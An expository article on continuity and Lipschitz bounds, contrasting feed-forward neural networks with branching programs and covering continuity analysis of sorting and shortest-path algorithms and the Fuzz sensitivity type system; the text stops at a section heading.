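# Continuity and Lipschitz bounds in neural networks and in programs

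## Continuity, Lipschitz constants and branching

A function is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as desired by making the change in its input small enough. It is Lipschitz if the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A standard feed-forward neural network, which passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, computes a Lipschitz function. A program written by hand often does not, because it can test a condition and do unrelated things depending on the result. This difference affects what one can prove about a system's behavior on all inputs after examining only some of them.

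*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) collects essays that David Parnas wrote on resigning from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme. In the first, he tried to explain why software fails more often than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe analog devices, so a small change of input brings a correspondingly small change of output, and the devices can contain "no hidden surprises". Older digital devices had so few states that engineers could test them all. Software has an enormous number of states with little repetition among them, and the functions that describe it "are not continuous functions". Parnas thought logic might replace calculus as the mathematics for software, but judged that it could not yet cope with even small systems.

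Testing a program at two inputs does not show that it works for the inputs between them. Edsger Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, explained this by contrast with a hammer. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, people try it on the smallest and the largest and trust it for the rest. But code that converts a sensor reading can pass at 10 and at 20 and still contain the line "if the reading is 17, return 0". Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues, in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems*, conclude more generally that where behaviour involves discrete choices, "there is no basis for extrapolating from examined to unexamined cases".

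Continuity alone would not fix this, because a continuous function can return the right value at 10 and at 20 and still have a tall, narrow spike at 17. The hammer test works because of a stronger property that Dijkstra also mentions, monotonicity, which means that the behaviour changes in only one direction as the nail gets bigger. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) built a verification method that combines an analysis of monotonicity with a set of tests. If a function never decreases, its values at two tested inputs bound its values at every input in between. Functions with many inputs are seldom monotonic, and for them a limit on steepness is the useful additional property.

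### Definitions

A function f is continuous at an input x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x has an output within ε of f(x). For example, squaring is continuous at x = 3. Keeping the input within 0.016 of 3 keeps the output within 0.1 of 9, and a stricter tolerance only requires a smaller δ. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) applies this definition to software by treating a program as a function from the starting values of its variables to their final values.

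The Lipschitz condition replaces the two tolerances with a single number. The function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K × distance(x, y)

holds for all inputs x and y. The function 3x + 2 has constant 3, because moving x by any amount moves the output by three times as much. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century professor at Bonn. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled constants, Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864, while studying Fourier series, and later used the condition to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

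A Lipschitz constant is global if it holds on the whole input space. Many functions have only local constants, which hold on a stated region. For squaring, x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), so between 0 and 10 the output moves at most 20 times as far as the input. Between 0 and 100 the constant is 200, and no constant works on the whole real line. For a differentiable function on an interval, the constant is the steepest slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the version for several inputs, which uses the length of the gradient instead of the slope.

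The exponential function e^x is continuous everywhere but has no global Lipschitz constant. A step from x to x + 1 raises the output by about 1.72 × e^x, which is 1.72 at x = 0 and roughly 37,800 at x = 10, and for large enough x the increase exceeds any proposed constant K. On the interval from 0 to 10, e^x does have a local constant of about 22,000. Chaudhuri and colleagues use this example to show that continuity is a weak guarantee of robustness, since e^x hugely amplifies errors in its input. Parnas's "correspondingly small" changes describe a Lipschitz function with a modest constant, not just a continuous one. A continuous function can also lack a Lipschitz constant on a short interval. The square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as far, and the ratio grows without bound as the step shrinks.

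If a function's Lipschitz constant is known, tests also limit its outputs at untested inputs. Suppose f has constant 2 and tests at 0 and 1 both returned 0. Every input between them is within 0.5 of a tested one, so every output between them is within 1 of zero. Closer tests give tighter limits. If f has constant K and two tests are a distance s apart, the output at any input between them is within K × s / 2 of the output at the nearest tested input.

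A function's Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure distance. Consider a function that adds up n numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. If the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, the constant is n, because all the pixels may change by that amount in the same direction. With ordinary Euclidean distance it is √n, and if the distance is the sum of all the pixel changes, it is 1. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the same function has a constant of 10,000, 100 or 1. A statement such as "this network has Lipschitz constant 5" is therefore incomplete without the distances used on the input and the output. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use standard distances like these but note that researchers have proposed others and that choosing an adequate one is still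 an open problem.

### Why feed-forward networks are Lipschitz

The argument needs one rule, which is that Lipschitz constants multiply under composition. If f has constant K₁ and g has constant K₂, then applying f and then g gives a function with constant at most K₁ × K₂, because f maps two inputs at distance d to values at distance at most K₁d, and g maps those to outputs at distance at most K₂K₁d. When a network sums two functions, the constant of the result is at most the sum of their constants, so a layer with constant K whose input is added back to its output has constant at most 1 + K.

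A feed-forward network is a long composition of two kinds of steps. One kind, an affine layer, multiplies its input vector by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a fixed vector b. The difference between two outputs is W times the difference between their inputs, because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For Euclidean distance, this is the spectral norm of W, which is finite for any finite matrix.

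The other step is an activation function, applied to each number separately. The most common is ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the distance between two positive inputs stays the same, two negative inputs both become 0, and the distance between a positive and a negative input shrinks. Other activations also have Lipschitz constants. One is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues correct its constant from a published figure of 1 to 1/4.

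Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a finite upper bound on the constant of the whole network, whatever values the weight matrices have after training. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, is Lipschitz. Training does not supply the value of the network's constant, and the product of the layers' constants is usually a large overestimate.

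### A threshold and a ramp

The program "if x is at least 0.5 return 1, else return 0" has no Lipschitz constant. The inputs 0.5 and 0.5 − h give outputs that differ by 1, however small h > 0 is, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/h, which exceeds any K when h is small enough. The program is also discontinuous at 0.5, the boundary of the guard, where an arbitrarily small change in x can flip the condition.

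A network of two ReLU units can come close to it. The function

ReLU(10(x − 0.45)) − ReLU(10(x − 0.55))

is 0 up to x = 0.45, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.55, and stays there. Its constant is 10. Replacing the 10 by 1,000 and moving the two corners to 0.4995 and 0.5005 gives a ramp a hundred times as steep.

| Input | Threshold program | Ramp of slope 10 | Ramp of slope 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
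| 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.501 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the gentle ramp, an error of 0.01 in the input changes the output by at most 0.1. For the steep ramp, the same calculation gives a bound of 10, which is true but useless because the output always stays between 0 and 1. Anyone who tests the steep ramp at a handful of points will probably miss the slope and see what looks like a branch. A network can approximate a jump as closely as its weights allow, but a closer approximation requires a larger Lipschitz constant.

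A function can also branch and still be continuous. ReLU is itself a branch, "if x is positive return x, else return 0", but it is continuous because both alternatives give 0 at x = 0. The threshold program jumps because its alternatives give different values at the threshold. Chaudhuri and colleagues make this point central to their reply to Parnas. They accept that branching is the most basic reason for discontinuity in software, and that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but they show that many everyday programs full of branches, including sorting, are Lipschitz.

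### Scores and labels

Nearly every image classifier does contain a jump in one place, its output. The output is a label, such as "cat" or "dog", and nothing lies between the labels. The natural distance between two labels is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Zhou and colleagues prove that a classifier with such an output is continuous only if it returns the same label for every input.

A continuous label must be the same for every input. With a tolerance of one half, continuity gives every input a neighbourhood in which all inputs share its label, since a different label would be at distance 1. The inputs labelled "cat" therefore form an open set (one that contains a little room around each of its points), and so do the remaining inputs. But the input space, a solid block of possible pixel values, is connected, which means it cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets that do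 not overlap. So if any input is labelled "cat", all of them are. In a slow blend from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog, by contrast, the label has to jump somewhere, because it differs between the two ends and has no intermediate values to pass through.

The network avoids the contradiction by computing continuous scores, one per class, rather than computing the label directly. A final operation, arg max, picks the class with the highest score, and this operation is a branch in the full sense. Brau and colleagues say explicitly that by a Lipschitz classifier they mean one whose score function is Lipschitz.

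A Lipschitz bound on the scores still gives some control over the label. If each score has Lipschitz constant K and the input moves by a distance d, the highest score falls by at most Kd and any other score rises by at most Kd. The label therefore cannot change while 2Kd is smaller than the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. With a margin of 0.8 and a K of 1, the label stays the same for every input change smaller than 0.4. At the decision boundary the margin is zero and no guarantee is possible, because an arbitrarily small change can alter the label. Zhou and colleagues also consider classifiers that may return a set of labels. Such a classifier can be robust everywhere, but it has to return more than one label for some inputs unless the original classifier is constant.

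### Exact reals, integers and text

Comparisons between exactly represented real numbers do not always return an answer, although the contrast between a program that jumps and a continuous network assumes that they do. In computable analysis, the theory of computing with such numbers, a program receives a real number as an endless sequence of increasingly accurate rational approximations and produces approximations of the result. It computes each output approximation from finitely many input approximations, so inputs that agree closely enough lead to the same output approximation. Every computable function on the reals is therefore continuous. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) starts from this standard fact.

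The threshold program is then impossible to write, because if x is exactly 0.5, no finite number of approximations can rule out that x is slightly less. Bauer, Park and Simpson (2024), in *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation*, describe a language in which the test "x < y" runs forever when the two numbers are equal. Programmers can instead use a soft comparison, which always finishes but may give either answer when x and y are very close. Rounding has the same problem. Steinberg, Théry and Thies (2019), in *Computable Analysis and Notions of Continuity in Coq*, point out that no program computes the least integer greater than a given real number.

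Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that their programs work on infinitely precise reals and that an oracle answers every comparison immediately. Physical computers avoid it by storing only rounded numbers. Boche and colleagues prove that the obstacle to computing classifiers disappears once the inputs lie on a discrete grid, but no program can always round an exact real onto that grid either.

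On a grid, however, continuity means very little. Two different integers are at least 1 apart, so the only arbitrarily small change to an integer is no change, and every program on integers is continuous. The same holds for the numbers in a real processor. In double-precision arithmetic, the nearest number below 0.5 is 2⁻⁵⁴ away, so the threshold program is Lipschitz with a constant of about 18 million billion. The remaining contrast between networks and programs is the size of the constant. This is one reason to analyse both as if they worked on real numbers, where a jump is a discontinuity.

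The choice of distance also matters more for discrete data. Flipping one bit can change an eight-bit number from 0 to 128, which is the smallest possible change in bits but a large change in value. Dijkstra held that computing has "no meaningful metric" in which small changes go with small effects, and never will. That is too strong for programs on numerical data, where sorting is a counterexample, but it is plausible for text. "The patient is now stable" and "The patient is not stable" differ by a single letter. A system that reads medical notes should treat the two sentences very differently, so a small Lipschitz constant with respect to spelling would be a defect.

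## Sorting and shortest-path programs proved continuous

Sorting an array of numbers is a Lipschitz function with constant 1, although every standard sorting program is full of branches. Suppose each item of an array changes by at most ε. The k smallest items were no larger than the old k-th smallest value, so after the change they are at most ε above it. The new array therefore has at least k items at or below this limit, so its k-th smallest value is at most ε above the old one. The same argument with the two arrays swapped shows that the k-th smallest value falls by at most ε. For example, the array (5, 2, 2.1) sorts to (2, 2.1, 5). If noise turns it into (4.9, 2.1, 2), it sorts to (2, 2.1, 4.9). The last two items have switched order, but no value in the sorted array has moved by more than 0.1.

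This argument is about sorting in general, so it applies to a given piece of code only after someone has shown that the code sorts. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues (2011), in *Proving Programs Robust*, consider proofs of this kind too specialised to automate. In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Hamlet concluded that, for programs with loops, "it is not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity". Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010), in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, instead proved continuity from the program text, statement by statement, without first establishing what the program computes.

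### A rule for branches

Their analysis derives continuity judgments. Each judgment means that a given program is continuous from each of the chosen input variables to each of the chosen output variables, at every starting state that satisfies a given condition. The distance between two arrays is the largest difference between items at the same position, and arrays of different lengths are infinitely far apart.

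The simplest judgments concern assignments such as x := 3x + y, which are always continuous because the analyzed language's only arithmetic operations are addition and multiplication. A program that runs one continuous program after another is also continuous, provided the first leaves the variables in a state where the judgment about the second applies.

For a conditional, "if b then P₁ else P₂", the rule has two requirements. P₁ and P₂ must each be continuous, and they must produce the same outputs on the boundary of the guard b. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate it with

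if x > 2 then x := x/2 else x := −5x + 11

An arbitrarily small change in x can flip the test only at x = 2. At that point, x/2 and −5x + 11 both equal 1, so the program is continuous. If the 11 were 12, the second branch would give 2 at the boundary, and the output would drop suddenly from 2 to 1 as x rose past 2.

The rule is practical because the check only compares two pieces of code at the states where x = 2, without considering small changes. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, can often do this automatically, and the 2010 prototype used the solver Z3. By contrast, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a type system that Reed and Pierce published soon afterwards assigns an infinite constant to any program with a conditional branch.

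The analysis is sound, so any program it accepts is continuous. It is also incomplete, so it rejects some continuous programs. One reason is that its simple formula for the boundary may cover too many states. For example, the guard x² < 0 is never true, so no change in x can flip it, but the formula gives x² = 0 as its boundary. If the two branches differ at x = 0, the rule fails even though only one branch can ever run.

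Bubble Sort passes the test. It goes through an array repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items whenever A[i] > A[i+1]. The boundary consists of the states where A[i] = A[i+1], and swapping two equal numbers leaves the array unchanged. The two branches differ only in their effect on t, a temporary variable that holds a number during the swap, so the judgment leaves t out of the list of outputs. This is safe because the program always writes to t before reading it, so the old value of t cannot affect the array.

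### Loops and ties

For a loop, the basic idea is induction. If the body is continuous, a small change before the first pass causes a small change after it, which causes a small change after the second pass, and so on. The difficulty is that the changed run may stop earlier or later than the original. Consider

while x < 10 do x := x + 1

Starting from 0, the loop ends at exactly 10. Starting from −0.001, it reaches 9.999, makes another pass and ends at 10.999. The loop is therefore discontinuous even though its body is continuous.

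Chaudhuri and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call synchronized termination, which requires that one more pass leave the relevant variables unchanged on the boundary of the loop's guard. Here the boundary is x = 10, where another pass would change x to 11, so the condition fails. If the body instead set x to the smaller of x + 1 and 10, an extra pass at 10 would leave x unchanged, and the loop would be continuous. Bubble Sort's loops count with integers, which arbitrarily small changes cannot alter, so the original and changed runs make the same number of passes.

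The loop rule is too weak to prove that Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is continuous. The algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from a starting node to every other node of a network. It keeps a provisional distance for each node. In each pass it picks the unfinished node with the smallest provisional distance and checks whether going through that node shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

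Suppose roads of length 1 lead from the start to towns A and B, and a third town, C, is 2 from A and 5 from B. Since A and B are tied, the program may pick A first, which sets C's distance to 3. If the road to A is 1.001 long instead, the program picks B first and sets C's distance to 6. A change of 0.001 in the input has changed C's distance by 3 after one pass, so the loop body is not continuous. But after the second pass the program has processed both towns, and C's distance is 3 in the original run and 3.001 in the changed one.

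Epoch induction handles this by grouping all consecutive passes that are tied at the start into one epoch. A small change can reorder the passes within an epoch, but later passes still come after it. The order within the epoch does not affect the state at its end, so each epoch is continuous and the induction can go from epoch to epoch. The 2010 paper calls the ends of such stretches "synchronization points", where the values in the changed run come back to those in the original. Sometimes a programmer has to mark the epochs because the analysis does not find them by itself.

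### From continuity to a Lipschitz constant

A continuous program can still be arbitrarily steep. To get a Lipschitz constant, Chaudhuri and colleagues analyze one control-flow path at a time, where a path is the sequence of statements that the program executes on one input. A single path has no branches, only additions, multiplications and copying, so it computes a smooth function whose slope an analysis can bound.

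By the decomposition theorem, a program is K-Lipschitz if it is continuous and every control-flow path computes a K-Lipschitz function on the inputs that follow it. This holds because the straight line between any two inputs divides into stretches on which the program follows a single path. Within each stretch, the output changes by at most K times the length of the stretch, and continuity rules out a jump where two stretches meet. The total change in output is therefore at most K times the distance between the inputs.

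For the program with the test x > 2, the theorem gives a constant of 5, the larger of its branches' slopes in absolute value (1/2 and 5). Both conditions are necessary. The threshold program from the previous section has slope 0 on each path but is discontinuous. The program "if x > 0 then x² else x" is continuous but has no global constant, because the slope of x² grows without limit.

In the 2011 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues state the theorem for any set of starting states, which is too general because the straight line between any two inputs has to stay inside the set. For example, a program that returns 100 for positive x and 0 otherwise is continuous if its inputs must be at least 1 or at most −1, since no allowed input is near the boundary at 0. Both paths through the program have slope 0, but moving from −1 to 1 changes the output by 100. The theorem holds on the whole space and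 on regions without gaps or dents, such as a block of allowed pixel values.

#### Lipschitz matrices

The analysis bounds the slopes with a Lipschitz matrix, which has a row and a column for every variable. The entry in row z and column x bounds how far the final value of z moves per unit of change in the starting value of x. The matrix for two statements in sequence is the product of their matrices, by the chain rule. For a conditional, the analysis can keep the matrices of both branches or merge them by taking the larger of each pair of entries.

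An example from the 2011 paper shows the merging:

if x ≤ y then z := −2x + y else z := 3y + x

The branches have slopes of size 2 and 1 in x, and 1 and 3 in y, so the merged matrix has the entries 2 and 3. These bounds are correct for each path, but the program is discontinuous at x = y = 1, where the first branch gives −1 and the second gives 4. A Lipschitz matrix therefore establishes a Lipschitz constant only if the program is separately proved continuous.

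For Bubble Sort, the matrix has one row for the array A and one for the temporary variable t. For the statement t := A[i], both rows are (1, 0), because afterwards A and t each depend on the old array with slope 1 and neither depends on the old t. Multiplying this matrix by itself leaves it unchanged. The entries stay at 0 or 1 however many swaps the program makes, and the constant is 1. This is because Bubble Sort only copies the numbers in the array and never does arithmetic on them. Any continuous program of this kind has a constant of at most 1.

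The Bellman–Ford algorithm, another way to find shortest distances, does perform arithmetic. It repeatedly goes through all the edges of a network. For an edge from v to w, it checks whether the distance to v plus the length of the edge is less than the current distance to w, and if so, it records the sum as the new distance to w. At the point where the result of this check changes, the two numbers are equal, so recording the new one changes nothing and the program is continuous.

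Each update adds an edge length to a distance, so the entry in the Lipschitz matrix that connects distances to edge lengths grows by 1. A network with N edges requires at most N² updates, so the bound is N². The true constant is N, because a shortest route uses no edge more than once, whereas the matrix can count the same edge's error repeatedly in one distance. If a network has 10 edges and each recorded length may be wrong by up to 1 km, no shortest distance can be wrong by more than 10 km, but the proof only guarantees 100 km.

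For Dijkstra's algorithm, the analysis gives a Lipschitz constant of N, the best possible. The 2011 paper explains that a single pass may update several distances in turn, so a crude bound for one pass is at least 2, and multiplying the bounds for N passes gives a number that grows like 2^N. The analysis instead tracks how often the program uses each input. Dijkstra's algorithm adds each edge length at most once, so each length can contribute its error only once.

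The 2011 paper also reports a constant of N for Bellman–Ford, whereas the 2012 article gives N². The later figure fits the code better because each sweep reuses every edge length, so the argument that relies on each length being used once does not cover the whole loop.

### Results on 13 algorithms

Chaudhuri and colleagues tried the system on 13 algorithms they knew to be continuous. It proved 11 of them continuous and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of those 11. The table lists the algorithms named in the 2012 article, with N as the input size.

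| Algorithm | Output | Best constant | Constant proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble Sort, Merge Sort, Selection Sort | Sorted array | 1 | 1 |
| Quick Sort | Sorted array | 1 | None |
| Dijkstra | Shortest distances | N | N |
| Prim, Kruskal | Cost of the cheapest connecting tree | N | N |
| Bellman–Ford | Shortest distances | N | N² |
| Floyd–Warshall | Shortest distances | N | Exponential in N³ |

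The system could not prove Quick Sort continuous, although Quick Sort computes exactly the same function as Bubble Sort. The failures therefore depend on how a program is written as well as on the function it computes. The system did prove Floyd–Warshall continuous, but the constant it found, N³, is of no practical use because it is already 27 when N = 3.

The figure of 11 out of 13 measures how well the prover works on continuous programs, not how common such programs are. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the 2012 article, suggests that coarse testing works in practice because programmers "naturally strive toward continuity". That may be true, but a set of textbook algorithms chosen for their continuity cannot show whether it is. The programs are also only a few lines long, and for some of them a person had to mark epochs, supply facts about loops or rewrite code into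 a form the tool could handle.

The 2011 paper includes one example from industry, a fragment of a car's transmission controller. It takes the speed and the throttle angle, chooses third or fourth gear, and sets two pressures. The tool gave the first pressure, which never changes, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and rejected the second as discontinuous. But in the printed code the second pressure is also constant, because the last line sets it to 1,000 if the gear is at least 3, and the gear is always 3 or 4. The conditional rule fails on this line because at gear = 3 one branch sets the pressure to 1,000 and the other, which never runs, leaves it at 0. Either the printed code contains a mistake or the tool rejected a constant, so a rejection is only a reason to look more closely at the code.

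Every program on integers is trivially continuous, but its Lipschitz constant can still be informative. The analysis treats the integers as real numbers, and any constant it proves for the resulting program also holds on the integers. This works for Bubble Sort but not for "if x > 0 then x := x + 1", which jumps at 0 on the reals although it has constant 2 on the integers. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a variant of the analysis that handles such cases by replacing continuity with a slightly weaker condition.

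A proved Lipschitz constant can also justify skipping work. Suppose a loop calls a slow function on every pixel of an image, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A compiler could make the program reuse the previous pixel's result instead of calling the function again. The new program behaves like the original running on a slightly different image. If the original has constant K and no pixel value differs from its substitute by more than ε, the final output is off by at most Kε. The 2011 paper proves the necessary constants for several loops in a program that tracks people's bodies in video. In other loops, skipping work does little harm in experiments, but the analysis cannot prove why.

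### Shortest distances and shortest routes

A shortest-path program can return both the length of the shortest route and the route itself, but only the length is Lipschitz. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 10.01. If the first gets slower by 0.02 minutes, the best time rises only from 10 to 10.01, but the recommended route switches to the second. Chaudhuri and colleagues set the distance between two different routes to infinity, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists for the route. A finite distance, such as 1 between any two different routes, would still leave a jump at every tie.

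The length of the shortest path is Lipschitz because it is the minimum over a fixed collection of routes. Each route has at most N edges, so if every edge length changes by at most ε, each route's length changes by at most Nε, and so does the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the tree of least total length that connects all the nodes of a network. Its total length is Lipschitz with constant N, although the choice of edges can change abruptly. A classifier's highest score likewise varies continuously, while its label can jump.

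The optimal value of a knapsack problem can also jump. The problem is to choose, from items with costs and values, the set with the highest total value that fits a fixed budget. If only the values change, the affordable sets stay the same and the best total is Lipschitz with constant N. If the costs change, the affordable sets can change. With a budget of 5 and a single item that costs 5 and is worth 100, the best total is 100. If the cost rises to 5.001, the item is unaffordable and the best total drops to 0. A slight drop in the budget has the same effect. Taking the maximum of a fixed set of continuous options is continuous, but a yes-or-no test that decides which options are available is usually discontinuous.

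### ReLU as a conditional

ReLU satisfies the conditional rule because its two branches, x and 0, are continuous and agree at the boundary x = 0. The absolute value function, which Chaudhuri and colleagues use to introduce the rule, satisfies it for the same reason.

The other steps of a feed-forward ReLU network are additions and multiplications by fixed weights. The network performs its steps in a fixed order, with no loops whose length depends on the input. By the rule for sequences, the whole network is continuous whatever its weights are.

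Using the decomposition theorem to prove that a program has Lipschitz constant K requires a proof that the program is continuous and a bound on the slope of every path. For ordinary code, the continuity proof has to handle the program's particular branches and loops, and it can fail even for a continuous program like Quick Sort. For a ReLU network, the argument at x = 0 proves continuity once, before training begins, so only the slopes remain to be bounded.

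The advantage comes from how the network is built, not from learning, so a hand-written program made of the same operations has it too. A network loses it if the last step is to choose the label with the highest score.

Bounding the slopes can still be hard. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and each combination of active and inactive units is a control-flow path. The network is affine on each path, so its slope there is easy to compute, but a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths (about 10³⁰), too many to check individually.

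Merging the paths makes the calculation fast and the answer less accurate. The gentle ramp of the previous section was

ReLU(10(x − 0.45)) − ReLU(10(x − 0.55))

Below 0.45 both units are inactive and the slope is 0. Between 0.45 and 0.55 only the first is active and the slope is 10. Above 0.55 both are active and their slopes cancel to 0. The exact Lipschitz constant is therefore 10. A Lipschitz matrix records only the size of each slope and keeps the larger value from the two branches, so it assigns 10 to each unit. Without the minus sign between them, the two numbers add to 20. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

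### Rounding errors and properties of data

Rounding can make a program take a different branch from the one it would take with exact arithmetic. Researchers call this an unstable test. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work in which Goubault and Putot bounded the errors that unstable tests cause in numerical programs. Goubault and Putot used abstract interpretation, a method that calculates with descriptions of many values at once, such as ranges.

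If the branches give the same value at the boundary, an unstable test causes only a limited error. In the program with the test x > 2, suppose the exact value of x is 2.001 and the rounded value is 1.999. The program returns 1.0005 for the exact value and 1.005 for the rounded one. The difference is 0.0045, which is within the bound of 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 given by the Lipschitz constant of 5. In the threshold program, an unstable test causes an error of 1, however small the rounding error.

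The analyses so far measure the distance between raw values, which is often unsuitable for files or text. Campion and colleagues generalise the Lipschitz condition so that it compares chosen properties of the data. A program f has abstract Lipschitz constant k if

distance(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k × distance(η(x), η(y))

for all inputs x and y, where η keeps only the relevant property of an input and ρ does the same for an output.

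One of their examples is a simple malware detector that counts how often a suspicious byte appears in a file. The input property is the number of times each byte occurs, and the output property is the count rounded into bands of ten (0–9, 10–19 and so on). Reordering the bytes leaves the input property unchanged, so it must not change the band. Adding, deleting or replacing one byte changes the count by at most 1, which moves the result by at most one band. The constant is 10, the width of a band. File length would be a bad input property because "aaaa" and "bbbb" have the same length, so their distance would be 0, but they may contain very different numbers of the suspicious byte.

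Their deductive system proves such constants from the structure of the code. If every value counts as its own property, the system reduces to an extended version of the rules from the 2012 article. With other properties, two programs with finite constants k₁ and k₂ may not have a finite constant when they run in sequence, because the property measured after the first may be unrelated to the property measured before the second. The system therefore requires a conversion factor t such that distances in the second property are at most t times distances in the first. The combined constant is k₁ × t × k₂. If no finite t exists, the system returns an infinite constant, which is correct but places no limit on how much the output can change.

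The system also adds a rule for loops with no known limit on the number of passes. The 2012 rules need such a limit to compute a constant. The new rule uses the set of all states the loop could reach after any number of passes, and requires a distance that behaves well as this set grows. Suppose the same property applies before and after each pass, and differences add up when sets of states merge. If one pass has constant k below 1, the whole loop has constant at most 1 + k/(1 − k). For k = 1/2 this is 2, and for k = 1 or more the bound is infinite. If the distance combines differences by taking the largest instead of adding them, k = 1 still gives a constant of 1.

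## Fuzz, a language whose types bound sensitivity

A programming language can build the Lipschitz condition into its types, so that the compiler rejects any program whose declared constant it cannot confirm. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presents such a language, which later papers call Fuzz. Researchers in this area call the Lipschitz constant sensitivity, and they call a function c-sensitive if its constant is at most c.

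### Counting the uses of a variable

Every type in Fuzz has a distance defined between its values. The distance between two real numbers is the absolute value of their difference. The distance between two lists of the same length is the sum of the distances between corresponding items, and lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. Fuzz has two types of pairs. In one, the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their components, and in the other it is the larger of those distances.

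The type A ⊸ B contains only the 1-sensitive functions from A to B. Fuzz expresses other constants with the type !c A, which has the same values as A but with all distances multiplied by c. The functions of type !c A ⊸ B are exactly the c-sensitive functions from A to B. For example, doubling has type !2 ℝ ⊸ ℝ. The ordinary arrow type, A → B, puts no limit on a function's sensitivity.

The type checker finds sensitivities by counting uses of each variable. The expression x uses x once. For a sum of two expressions, the checker adds their counts. If a program passes an expression to a c-sensitive function, the checker multiplies all the expression's counts by c.

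In x + x, each x has a count of 1, so the sum has a count of 2. The function that maps x to x + x therefore has type !2 ℝ ⊸ ℝ, and the checker rejects the type ℝ ⊸ ℝ.

Now take the weighted sum 3x + y/2, where 3x is written as x + x + x and y/2 applies a built-in halving function of sensitivity 1/2 to y. The count of x is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The count of y is 1 before halving and 1/2 after it. If x moves by 0.1 and y by 0.4, the result moves by at most 3 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5.

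The theorem that justifies this calculation is called metric preservation. Suppose the checker assigns the counts r₁, …, rₙ to a program's variables, and two runs start from values at distances s₁, …, sₙ. Then the distance between the results is at most

r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ

and if this sum is finite, either both runs finish or neither does.

Counting ignores cancellation, so the result can be too large. For example, x − x is always 0 but has a count of 2. Reed and Pierce list (x + |x|)/2, which equals ReLU, as an example of a 1-sensitive function. If absolute value is built in, the checker finds the exact constant, 1, because x + |x| has a count of 2 and halving the expression halves the count. For the gentle ramp from the earlier sections, the count is 20, the same overestimate the Lipschitz matrix gave.

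### Tests on real numbers

True and false are infinitely far apart in Fuzz, so a function that takes a truth value can return two very different results and still be 1-sensitive. The infinite distance also makes it harder for functions that return a truth value to have finite sensitivity. The test "x is above 0" has no finite sensitivity, but a smaller positive distance between true and false would not change that, because the test's result jumps at 0.

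A conditional that begins with such a test also has infinite sensitivity. The rule for conditionals covers values that carry data together with a tag, and it multiplies the sensitivity of the tested expression by the number of times the branches use the data. True and false carry no data, so this number could be 0. If the checker then treated 0 × ∞ as 0, it would give the threshold program a sensitivity of 0, as if its output never changed. Reed and Pierce avoid this by allowing only positive counts. *A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2017) allows a count of 0 but sets 0 × ∞ to ∞ in this rule.

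Some branches do not test real numbers. A Fuzz program can branch on whether a list is empty, for instance, because small changes to the numbers in a list cannot change its length. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore go too far when they remark that Fuzz gives an infinite constant to any program with a conditional branch.

Sorting is harder, because ordinary sorting programs compare two numbers and branch on the answer. Reed and Pierce instead supply a built-in compare-and-swap function, cswp, which takes a pair of numbers and returns them with the smaller one first. It has sensitivity 1 because, as in Bubble Sort, swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. (Some neural networks use the same operation as an activation function.)

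With cswp, insertion sort passes the checker. To insert 2.1 into the sorted list (2, 5), the program applies cswp to 2.1 and 2, puts 2 at the front of the result, and then inserts 2.1 into the remaining list (5). It never copies a number, so every count stays at 1 and the whole program is 1-sensitive. But it cannot stop early when it finds the right place, so it always takes on the order of n² steps to sort n numbers. Reed and Pierce could also write bitonic sort, which takes on the order of n(log n)² steps, but they left open whether merge sort or quick sort is possible in Fuzz.

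The checker accepts the sensitivity of cswp without proof. *Forte* (2026) describes a sensitivity type system for Rust and reports that the earlier systems in this line all accept the declared types of their built-in functions without proof. Forte adds computer-checked proofs for these types.

### What Fuzz and the boundary check can each prove

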